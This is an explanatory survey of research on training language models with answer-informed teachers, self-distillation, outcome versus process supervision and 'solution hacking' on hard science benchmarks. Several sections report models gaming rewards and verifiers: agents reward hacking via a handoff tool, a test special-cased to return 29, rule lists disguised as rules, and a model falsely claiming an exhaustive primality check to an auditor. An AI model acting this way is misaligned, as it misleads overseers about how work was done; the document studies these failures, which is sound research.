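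Keeping the answer out of the prompt also partly protects against mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model working unaided will usually reach a different answer, and the filter will discard the attempt. A model that has seen the key may instead write reasoning that supports the wrong answer. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested this by planting wrong answers. Models given an answer to work from followed the planted one four to five times as often as models guided by a learned prompt.

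Finally, she can test the trained model on new problems without showing it the answers. Lee and colleagues found the damage by checking only answers, but they had to check the trained model's answers rather than those in the training data. They also needed a second model for comparison, because a drop is easy to miss when training improves the score overall.

Even this test can fail when a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's explanations of multiple-choice medical questions. They did not study the effect of showing the answer, but their results bear on what an answer checker can detect. Using the most common of 64 answers, the model's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 84.4 percent, so a supervisor with only the answer key would have concluded that the model had improved.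 But the share of reasoning steps that a judge model marked as false rose from 30.6 to 50.3 percent overall, and from 22.1 to 37.5 percent on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source also found more errors after training.

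## Self-distillation from a copy of the model that has seen the answer

Lee and colleagues showed that training on reasoning written to reach a known answer can make a model worse. Two methods published in January 2026 keep such reasoning out of the training data. In both, the model tries each problem without seeing the answer, and then a copy of the model that has seen the answer scores every token of the attempt.

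In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) call their version *on-policy self-distillation*. It is on-policy because the model trains on its own attempts, and self-distillation because the model learns from a copy of itself instead of a stronger model. They expected understanding a solution to be easier for a model than producing one, so the copy with the solution could guide the copy without it.

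### How the scoring works

Each problem x in the training data comes with a reference solution y⋆. The *student*, p_S, receives only the problem and generates an attempt ŷ of up to 1,024 tokens. The *teacher*, p_T, is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Its prompt contains the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, but it generates no text. The trainer runs the student's attempt through the teacher and records the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

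The loss for one attempt is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ D( p_T(· | x, y⋆, hₙ) ‖ p_S(· | x, hₙ) ),

and the trainer averages it over problems and attempts. Here θ stands for the student's adjustable weights, N is the number of tokens in the attempt, hₙ is the part of the attempt before position n, and the dot stands for every token that could come next. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Zhao and colleagues mainly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵥ p_T(v) log(p_T(v) / p_S(v)), where v runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when teacher and student agree.

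A simpler variant looks only at the tokens the student wrote. The score of the nth token is

Aₙ = log p_T(ŷₙ | x, y⋆, hₙ) − log p_S(ŷₙ | x, hₙ).

As *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) explains, training reinforces the tokens that are more likely under the teacher than under the student and suppresses those that are less likely.

Suppose the problem is 2 + 3 × 4, and the reference solution multiplies 3 by 4 and then adds 2. The student starts with "First add 2," which leads to the wrong answer, 20. The table shows invented probabilities, with only one alternative allowed at each position, such as "multiply" instead of "add."

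| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score Aₙ | Divergence D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.22 | 0.02 |
| add | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

For the second token, the divergence is 0.15 × log(0.15/0.60) + 0.85 × log(0.85/0.40) = 0.43. The loss for the attempt is (0.02 + 0.43 + 0)/3 = 0.15. Nearly all of it comes from "add," so training mainly makes "multiply" more likely at that point. A reward based on the final answer would have penalized all three tokens equally.

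The third token scores zero even though it is part of the mistake, because the teacher has to continue from what the student has already written. The next token after "First add" is probably "2" whether or not the teacher has seen the solution.

A score also measures only how the solution changes a token's probability, not whether the token is right. A student could correctly begin with "add four threes," but the teacher would probably give "add" a low score because the reference solution starts by multiplying.

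Words such as "wait" and "therefore" often produced larger divergences than the mathematics did, so Zhao and colleagues cap how much any vocabulary item can contribute at each position. Training became unstable without the cap.

### Feedback instead of a solution

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a closely related method, *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO). Its teacher is given feedback on the attempt, such as the error message from running a program. In one example, the model must write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the same model rescores its program with this feedback in the prompt, most token probabilities hardly change, and the large drops occur where the mistake is.

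If the environment reports only success or failure, SDPO shows the teacher a successful attempt at the same question, provided the student has produced one. SDPO also updates the teacher slowly toward the student during training, whereas Zhao and colleagues keep theirs fixed.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8 percent with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. On science questions and tool use, where the teacher saw successful attempts but no error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO averaged 66.6 percent. GRPO scored higher in three of the ten combinations of model and task.

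### The first results in mathematics

The next table shows Zhao and colleagues' reported results for Qwen3 models, as the average percentage of correct answers on three sets of competition problems. "Best" means the highest score at any point in training.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, after 100 steps | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
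| 4 billion | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation clearly beats GRPO only for the smallest model. For the other two, it comes out ahead only if one picks its best point in training. Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, that such picking inflates scores.

The saving in computing time is more impressive. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 50 steps with each method. Self-distillation took 0.66 GPU-hours and GRPO took 114, and the resulting models were about equally good at mathematics. Self-distillation was faster because it needs only one short attempt per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens.

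### What changes when the student writes the reasoning

In self-distillation, the student writes every token without seeing the answer, unlike a model given a hint in *STaR*. It therefore trains under the conditions it will face in use and cannot learn to copy an answer from its prompt.

This removes only part of the problem, because the loss covers tokens the student did not write as well as those it did. If the teacher has seen that the answer is 14, it may give a high probability to writing "14" immediately. Training then pushes the student to do the same before it has any basis for that answer. Robert and Qader call such shortcuts leakage.

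Self-distillation also lacks *STaR*'s check on whether attempts are correct. In a blog post about their method, Zhao and colleagues explain that it cuts attempts off before they reach an answer. They consider it an advantage that the model can also learn from failed attempts. But a supervisor who is good at checking results then has none to check. She contributes only the reference solution, so the value of her supervision depends largely on whether that solution is what improves the student.

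### Replacing or removing the solution

Putting a solution in the teacher's prompt reveals how to solve the problem, but it may also change how the model writes. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, separated the two effects by giving the teacher a solution to a different problem and telling it the solution was not a hint. The student improved at least as much as it did with the right solutions. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 20.4 percent before training, 31.1 percent after training with the right solutions and 41.4 percent after training with unrelated ones.

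They then tried other texts on the 4-billion model, which averaged 18.7 percent before training. Using a single algebra example for every problem raised the score to 28.5, and a version of it with an error and a wrong final answer raised the score to 29.6. Physics examples lowered the score to 15.9, and a worked solution to 1 + 1 lowered it to 4.3. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small differences mean little, but it is hard to see how a faulty solution to an unrelated problem could have taught the student the answer.

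Another explanation is the *thinking mode* of Qwen3 models, which makes them write a long block of reasoning before they respond. Zhao and colleagues turned this mode on for the teacher and off for the student during training. The student may therefore have learned from a more deliberate version of itself, regardless of which solution the teacher had read.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*) compared informed teachers, which had seen the answer, with uninformed teachers, which saw only the problem. When the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not, the uninformed teachers often did better. After 100 training steps, students of uninformed teachers scored 15.2 points higher than students of informed teachers at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points higher at 8 billion, when tested with thinking off. Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning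 arbitrage" because the student gets better at using an ability the model already had in thinking mode.

Sorting the published results by mode resolves their apparent contradictions. The table gives the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points. All the models are Qwen3, but the test sets differ.

| Experiment | Thinking: student / teacher / test | With the right solution | With something else |
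|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, average of three sizes | off / on / on | +2.4 | |
| Li, Xue and colleagues, same sizes | off / on / on | +2.7 | +1.9, problem only |
| Li, Xue and colleagues, same sizes | on / on / on | −2.8 | |
| Qiu and Agarwal, each of the three sizes | on / on / on | −1.9 to −3.6 | no training effect |
| Li, Xue and colleagues, same sizes | off / off / off | −0.6 | |
| Ichihara and colleagues, 4 billion | off / off / off | +4.4 | +7.4, unrelated solution |
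| Ichihara and colleagues, 8 billion | off / off / off | +10.7 | +21.0, unrelated solution |

The first two rows agree well, and the second suggests that about two thirds of the gain in the original setup did not require the solution. The rows in which everything is in thinking mode also agree, and in them the method hurts performance. The conflict is in the last three rows, where one work found large gains and the other a small loss in the same mode. Neither work explains the difference.

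Unrelated solutions do not always give better results than the right ones. Across five Qwen3 and OLMo models trained on attempts of up to 256 tokens, Li, Xue and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.9 points with the right solution and fell by 0.7 with an unrelated one. With attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, scores fell by 1.0 point in both cases.

Qiu and Agarwal also found evidence that solutions can help. When teacher and student are both in thinking mode and see the same prompt, their probabilities are identical at the start, so the student has nothing to learn from the teacher. Any gain must therefore come from showing the teacher the solution. With both in thinking mode, ordinary self-distillation lost accuracy, but a variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the signal that comes from the solution alone, gained 0.7 to 1.9 points.

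The method can also fail badly. Li, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model on mathematical reasoning until it scored 34.7 percent. Self-distillation then reduced its score to 2.0 percent, and the model almost stopped giving its answers in the required format.

### Why a bare answer gives so little signal

A supervisor who can only check results may have a final answer but no worked solution. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, measured how much a teacher's probabilities change when it is given only the final answer. On AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, the average absolute score per token was 0.039, which corresponds to a change in probability of about 4 percent. With full worked solutions on two other sets of mathematics problems, the averages were 0.53 and 0.90. The small signal from the final answer came mostly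 near the end of the attempt, where the student writes its own answer.

They also prove an upper limit on what an answer can reveal. If there are V possible answers, then

Σₜ I(oₜ; a⋆ | q, earlier tokens) ≤ log V,

where I is the information that the answer a⋆ provides about token oₜ of an attempt at question q. For AIME, log V is about 6.9, measured in natural units. Over an attempt of 500 tokens, that leaves about 0.014 per token, far too little to identify a wrong step in the middle.

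The limit applies only to the information in the answer. The teacher's wording can still shift for other reasons, since any change to a prompt can affect a model's style. This may be why a weak signal can still do harm. In tests by Li, Xue and colleagues on five models, showing the teacher only the answer lowered scores by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, more than showing it an unrelated solution did. Ichihara and colleagues also measured losses of 2.4 to 4.5 points with Qwen3-4B. But when Li, Hong and Lan trained a Qwen3-8B base model for 1,500 steps with answer-only teachers, it scored 27.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 24.5 percent for GRPO.

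Self-distillation may improve a model even when the answers shown to the teacher are wrong. When Li, Xue and colleagues showed the teacher correct whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0 to 39.9 percent. When they used a fixed rule to replace those answers with wrong ones, it improved to 42.2 percent. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse either way, falling from 63.5 percent to 57.4 with correct answers and 58.9 with wrong ones. A supervisor who saw only the smaller model's improvement would probably attribute it to her answer key being correct, although the model improved at least as much with wrong answers.

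She can guard against this mistake without understanding any mathematics. Qiu and Agarwal recommend training a second student, whose teacher sees only the problem, and comparing it with the first. When both use the same thinking mode throughout, the untrained model serves as the comparison.

### Teachers that can solve a problem but not find the mistake

The small models in these experiments could use the solutions, as Qiu and Agarwal showed by having the teacher write its own answers to problems that the model had failed in all of 12 attempts. The three model sizes solved between 0 and 3 percent of these problems when they tried again without the solution, and between 41 and 64 percent with it. Much of this was copying, since two judge models rated only 46 percent of the newly correct answers as standing on their own without the supplied solution.

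The teacher could also recover from a student's error. Continuing from just after the error, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a valid solution 88.5 percent of the time when it was given the reference solution and 63 percent of the time when it was not.

But it was poor at recognizing the error. When Qiu and Agarwal asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13 to 26 percent of the flawed attempts. They also rejected many sound ones, and were less accurate overall than if they had accepted every attempt. Some responses were unreadable and counted as wrong. A model that has the solution can apparently use it to start again without working out where the student went wrong.

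Self-distillation doesn't use such a verdict from the teacher, so the scores might still contain useful information that the model cannot put into words. Qiu and Agarwal tested this by going back to a point just before an error and having the student write four continuations of 128 tokens. They picked one based on the student's probabilities and one based on the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, then had the student finish each chosen continuation four times. The table shows how often the student succeeded.

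| Model size | Picked by the student | Picked by the informed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| 4 billion | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| 8 billion | 80.5 | 79.3 |

Only the smallest model's improvement is statistically reliable, and it did not appear on a second set of problems. Knowing the solution therefore did not measurably help the larger teachers choose between continuations, a task close to what the token scores are supposed to do.

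### Losing the habit of doubt

The teacher has read the solution, so it has little reason to write "wait, let me check that." Suppose the student writes "Wait" with probability 0.20 at a point where it might reconsider, and the teacher writes it with probability 0.05. The token then gets a score of −1.39, the same as the wrong step in the arithmetic example, even if reconsidering would have led the student to the correct answer.

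*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length. Their accuracy on competition problems fell by up to 17 percent of its original value. After training, the models wrote fewer phrases that verify, backtrack or hedge, even when corrected for length. The harm was greatest when the models had room for long reasoning, and it grew with the amount of information only the teacher had. Instruction-tuned models, which reason more briefly, benefited more reliably.

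Kaur and colleagues also trained models with a larger, stronger teacher. This helped when the teacher saw only the problem, but showing it privileged information reversed the gains. The harm from privileged information therefore does not depend on the teacher and student being the same model.

Less doubt does not necessarily make the reasoning shorter. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models that Li, Xue and colleagues studied wrote about 18 percent more after self-distillation and got fewer answers right.

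Self-distillation may also make a model's solutions less varied. Robert and Qader cite measurements on Qwen3-8B in which it raised the share of problems solved on a single attempt from 71.9 to 73.4 percent but lowered the share solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6 to 78.5 percent. The model became more reliable with its usual approach but lost some rarer approaches that also worked.

The loss of hesitation may matter for oversight as well as accuracy. A supervisor who cannot check a method can still look more closely where the model expresses doubt. If training removes the expressions of doubt without removing the errors, she loses one of her few clues. This worry is plausible but unconfirmed, because Kaur and colleagues counted the phrases but did not test whether they helped anyone find mistakes.

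### What a supervisor can supply without judging the steps

A critique of the student's own steps may be the most useful thing to show the teacher. In an experiment by Robert and Qader, a critic model copied the correct steps of an attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the student's style. Self-distillation with these critiques beat self-distillation with reference solutions by 5.27 percentage points and GRPO by 16.11. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities mainly where the reasoning failed, while a reference solution changed them throughout the attempt, including in correct steps, because it usually takes a different route and uses different words.

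A supervisor who knows only outcomes can provide the answer, but she can't write this critique because she doesn't know which steps are wrong. The method therefore seems to work best with a kind of supervision she can't give.

A supervisor who doesn't know the method can still give the teacher more than the bare answer. She can run a program and pass on the error message, as in SDPO. She can also pick out a successful attempt by its result and show the teacher that, which Li, Hong and Lan recommend over the bare answer. In their experiments, token scores stayed close to zero until the point where a failed attempt first differed from a successful one, and rose sharply there. Qwen3-8B reached 31.4 percent on AIME 2024 when the teacher saw a successful attempt, compared with 27.3 percent when it saw only the answer.

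This option is weakest on the hardest problems. If the student makes eight attempts, each with probability p of success, the expected share of attempts that fail while at least one other succeeds, giving the student a success to learn from, is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)⁷). That is about 65 percent when p is 0.25 but only 7 percent when p is 0.01.

It also brings back the dangers of outcome supervision. The successful attempt is chosen only for its result, so it may have succeeded by luck or by unapproved means. The teacher's scores will still push failed attempts toward it at the point where they diverged. In the date program, the successful attempt could be the one that returns 29 for the tested dates.

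The supervisor could instead give a model the answer and have it write the critique. Qiu and Agarwal tried something similar on a small scale. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for fixing it. The teacher then used both the instruction and the solution to write a correction, and the researchers kept the corrections that reached the right answer and made sense on their own.

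Students trained on these corrections became better at predicting them, but did worse than students trained by ordinary self-distillation when they had to continue from an error. This recovery test could show little benefit, because it used only 20 to 25 problems and the models could already solve most of them. Training only on corrections also lowered accuracy on five sets of competition problems, by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

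A critique of this kind is also conditioned on the answer, so the critic may object to a valid step because it differs from the reference, or accept a bad step because the result is right. A strong critic would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the supervisor would have to trust its critiques without being able to check them.

### Reward hacking and honesty

None of these experiments tests whether self-distillation makes a model more likely to game its reward or to misreport how it reached an answer. They measure accuracy, length, variety and the wording of the reasoning. Qiu and Agarwal come closest, using judges to look for copied solutions, but the judges examined teachers that had been given the solution, so copying it was hardly dishonest.

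In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) ran into reward hacking while training agents. Their teacher sees the actions that a stronger model took in a successful run, such as looking up a customer's order, but not the reasoning behind them, which many companies hide. In one of their two methods, the student acts without seeing this record and earns a reward for the result, minus a penalty for diverging from the teacher's probabilities. In the other, called π-Distill, the teacher acts, and both teacher and student train on its attempts at the same time. π-Distill did better than the usual practice of imitating the stronger model's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning.

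Penaloza and colleagues used a simulated customer service desk as one of their environments, where the agent could hand a customer over to a human. They removed this tool because it "consistently led to reward hacking." They also changed the scoring of a travel planning task after policies settled on unwanted behavior. They could make these changes because the misbehavior was easy to see. They do not report whether the privileged information made it more or less common.

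Some methods use the informed copy only to distribute credit. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) uses the final reward to decide whether to reinforce or suppress an attempt, and the difference between teacher and student to decide how strongly to adjust each token. *RELACE* divides credit among an agent's actions in a similar way. The student no longer has to imitate a teacher that has seen the answer, but a line of code that special-cases a test can still earn credit.

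Detailed feedback could make this worse. Suppose a failing test of the date program reports that it expected 29 days and got 28. A copy of the agent that has read this message will give more probability both to an edit that fixes the leap-year rule and to a line that returns 29 every time. Someone could test this by training one agent with the full messages and another with only "pass" or "fail," then counting how often each agent's programs fail on dates that neither agent has seen.

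## Correct answers reached by invalid methods on science benchmarks

Filtering by the final answer, as *STaR* does, works well only if correct answers usually come from sound reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often correct answers come from sound reasoning on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that *STaR* also used.

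A model with 70 billion parameters was trained in two ways. Outcome supervision used *STaR* without the hints, and process supervision used fine-tuning on full solutions written by people. Human annotators then read 200 solutions with correct answers from each resulting model and marked the wrong steps.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 23.5 | 19.8 |
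| Process supervision | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome supervision, reward model picks the solution | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Process supervision, reward model picks the solution | 14.8 | 4.4 |

The two kinds of training produced about equally accurate final answers but differed in the quality of their reasoning. Outcome supervision needed only a few tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. The exact rates of reasoning errors are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% error rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one was enough.

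In one problem, the model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly finds six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get 12. The arithmetic is correct but the stated reason for doubling is nonsense, and a filter that checks only final answers would keep the solution.

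The last two rows of the table use a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions. It was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores matched human judgments of the steps 85 percent of the time and the correctness of the final answer only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer. When they used its scores to choose the training data, the rate of wrong steps under outcome supervision fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

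This is encouraging for a supervisor who knows only the answers, but it may not hold outside mathematics. In a word problem, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so learning to predict right answers teaches the reward model something about right steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that on other tasks, bad behavior can improve the result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

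### What counts as solution hacking

In August 2026, Ren, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba looked for a similar problem in much harder questions. Their paper, *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, defines *solution hacking* as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step with a shortcut that bypasses the skill the question is meant to test. They write M(q) for the set of methods that experts would accept for question q. This set can include many methods besides the official solution, so an unusual method is not necessarily a hack.

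They apply three tests:

- **Targeted step.** Does the shortcut replace a step that the question is there to test? Guessing an incidental value does not count.
- **Bypassed skill.** Does the shortcut avoid the skill, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
- **Support for the answer.** Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that one candidate fits some of the conditions?

In one chemistry question, the model had to identify a salt of thallium. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the metal makes up 81 percent of its mass, as the question required, and stopped. Two short calculations would have ruled out the obvious alternatives, since the figure is 87 percent for the carbonate and 77 percent for the nitrate, but the model did neither. In another solution, which Ren and colleagues accept, the model derived an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of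 the salt before trying iron.

On a physics question about the shape of a hanging elastic rope, the model could not work out the forces, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. This is a rationalization in the sense used earlier, except that the answer came from the model's memory instead of its prompt.

Checking each step for errors is a poor way to find hacks, meaning solutions that reach the correct answer by an invalid method. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers, about half of them hacks. It found no error in 15 percent of the hacks but found small errors in 53 percent of the other solutions. A numerical search can have no errors in any step and still avoid the derivation the question asks for, so process supervision that only checks for errors would reward it.

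### How often it happens

Ren and colleagues gave 300 solutions to experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics or chemistry, one expert per solution. The experts judged 35.2 percent to be hacks. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an AI auditor had flagged, so this figure is not an estimate of how common hacks are.

They corrected for this using the experts' verdicts. In physics, the experts agreed with about 54 percent of the auditor's flags and found hacks in about 17 percent of the solutions it had passed. The auditor flagged about 13 percent of all physics solutions from these models, so the corrected hack rate is 0.54 × 13 + 0.17 × 87, or about 22 percent. The corrected rates for mathematics and chemistry were about 37 and 38 percent.

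In the larger study, a panel of three language models judged the solutions, and no model voted on its own solutions. The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to common textbook problems, 28.3 percent at Olympiad level, and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. These are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones, even though the definition requires a correct answer. The two harder groups also include some weak models. With only the newest version of each model family, the rates still rose steeply, from 2.2 to 16.1 to 26.3 percent.

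The share of *correct* answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2 to 44.1 percent. The table gives percentages for six of the eleven models on the two harder groups of questions.

| Model | Correct | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
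| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers but drops to third place when the flagged ones are excluded. Newer models were usually less prone to hacking than their predecessors. Over three versions of Gemini, for instance, the hacking rate on a common set of questions fell from 20.7 to 13.4 percent. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3 to 20.4 percent over three versions, then rose to 35.2 percent with the fourth.

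The panel caught only 61 percent of the hacks that the experts had found, and it wrongly flagged 17 percent of the solutions they had accepted. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but at these error rates the panel would undercount hacks only if they made up more than about 30 percent of a model's solutions. If 10 percent were hacks, the panel would flag 0.61 × 10 + 0.17 × 90, or about 21 percent.

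False alarms are probably rarer in practice than in the experts' sample, because that sample was full of suspicious cases and the panel flagged hardly anything on easy problems. Correcting the auditor's rates with the experts' verdicts also raised them in every subject. So the panel may well undercount on average, but the 8.2 percent for Gemini is not a safe minimum.

### Why shortcuts make up more of the correct answers on hard problems

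Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 5 percent of its attempts at any problem, and the shortcut gives the correct answer half the time. In 1,000 attempts, the model would use the shortcut 50 times and get 25 correct answers that way.

| Problem | Honest attempts that succeed | Correct by honest work | Correct by shortcut | Shortcut share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 855 | 25 | 3% |
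| Hard | 2% | 19 | 25 | 57% |

The model takes the shortcut equally often in both cases. The shortcut's share of correct answers rises because the model rarely solves the hard problem by a valid method, just as real repairs were rare in the flaky test example. A trainer who filters by answers would therefore get her worst data from the hard problems, where she most needs new examples.

This effect alone can't explain the rise from 2.2 to 37.4 percent, because those figures are shares of all solutions and the illustration keeps that share at 5 percent. The models must also have taken shortcuts more often on harder questions, or at least the panel must have judged that they did. Both effects appear in GPT-4.1's results. The panel flagged 60 percent of its solutions. Only about 7 percent of the flagged solutions were correct, compared with about 14 percent of the others, but there were enough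 of them to make up 44 percent of its correct answers.

Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate. PHYBench, a set of very hard physics problems, had a rate of 16 percent, compared with 42 percent for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than the formulas PHYBench requires.

Ren and colleagues also suggest that models use invalid methods because developers train them by reinforcement learning on final answers. Under such a reward, guessing and then checking is always better than giving up, and a guessed answer gets as much reward as a derived one. This is only a conjecture, because they studied finished models and did not train any to test it.

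*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) offers some support from a different kind of task, in which a model must find a rule that explains which trains are eastbound. A model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains, and some models disguised such a list as a rule by naming the particular cars of each train. Training with a check that accepted these lists led to shortcuts. A stricter check, which also required the rule to work on a logically equivalent version of the task, removed the incentive to take them. The stricter check is still outcome supervision, so at least in this case nobody had to judge the reasoning to remove that incentive.

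### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding the shortcuts, using four versions of an instruction that all let the model decline to answer if it had no rigorous solution. The guardrail version gives credit for a correct answer only if it follows necessarily from the reasoning, and permits an exhaustive search where that is the intended method. The strictest version requires the model to name its method before it starts and mark every key step as derived or guessed. The table shows percentages for three models on difficult questions.

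| Instruction | Correct | All solutions flagged | Correct and not flagged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0 |
| Guardrail | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Strictest | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

The strictest instruction lowered the models' accuracy by 8.2 points. Flagged answers account for 4.8 of those points, and answers the panel would have accepted account for the other 3.4. In physics, where few correct answers were hacks already, accepted answers fell from 26.7 to 20.9 percent. The guardrail version seems better, since it removed about a third of the correct answers that had come from hacks, with no overall loss of accepted answers.

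The second-to-last column did not rise on these questions when the models could no longer take shortcuts. It should have risen if the models had been able to solve the questions properly but had taken shortcuts instead. On Olympiad-level mathematics alone, another version of the instruction raised it from 51.9 to 56.2 percent, which suggests that the models could solve some of those problems properly when told to.

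A lower rate of flagged solutions could also mean that the models hid their shortcuts better. The panel of models judged these solutions, and Ren and colleagues found that their first AI auditor tended to check whether a text looked like a derivation, whereas the experts checked whether the model had done the work. In one solution, the model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The auditor accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

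An instruction like this affects only how the model answers at the time. Giving different instructions during training is a separate technique that researchers have used against cheating.

### A search that proves its answer

Ren and colleagues' main example of a hack is a model's solution to a question that gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, which is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave N. Ren and colleagues object that the model used a local search instead of the number theory the question was meant to test, and that it checked only that the product of its candidate primes was N.

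But for this question, matching the product proves the answer is correct. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorization into primes, so if six primes multiply to N, no other set of primes does. For example, to find three consecutive primes with a product of 1001, one can take the cube root, which is about 10, and try the primes nearby. Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1001, the answer must be 7, 11 and 13.

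The solution therefore supports its answer, unlike the thallium solution. Ren and colleagues' own guidelines accept trying candidates when that is a recognized method and the check is conclusive. Their objection has to be that the question was meant to test some other skill, but they do not say what the intended derivation is. Taking the root and searching near it seems a sensible way to find *consecutive* primes.

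This disagreement does not undermine most of the results. Numerical search and enumeration together made up about 16 percent of the hacks in mathematics and less than 6 percent in physics and chemistry. Most of the rest were guessed formulas or answers, as in the parabola and thallium salt examples. These shares are rough because the panel did not sort hacks into types very reliably.

Whether the search is acceptable depends on how the person will use the solution. If she needs the six primes, she can check that they are prime and multiply them together in a fraction of a second, so it makes no difference how the model found them. If she wants to know how good the model is at number theory, the method matters a lot, because this search would be useless for a number with two large prime factors far apart. If she trains a model on the solution, she is teaching the method along with the answer,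 so she should care which problems the method works on.

In the rope problem, by contrast, even someone who only wants the answer has to trust the derivation or the model's memory, because the answer "a parabola" gives her nothing to check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can now also check results far more complicated than six primes without relying on the method that produced them. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the main open problems in optimization. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) explains that, according to the conjecture, the diameter never exceeds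 some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of sides.

The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Huiberts writes that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because of the Lean certificate. She could not have checked it by examining an example, because the smallest polytope in the construction reportedly has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions.

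Some results allow both kinds of check. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space at each point, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The counterexample is an explicit map, so people can test it by calculation, as with the six primes. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verified it with a different proof checker, Isabelle.

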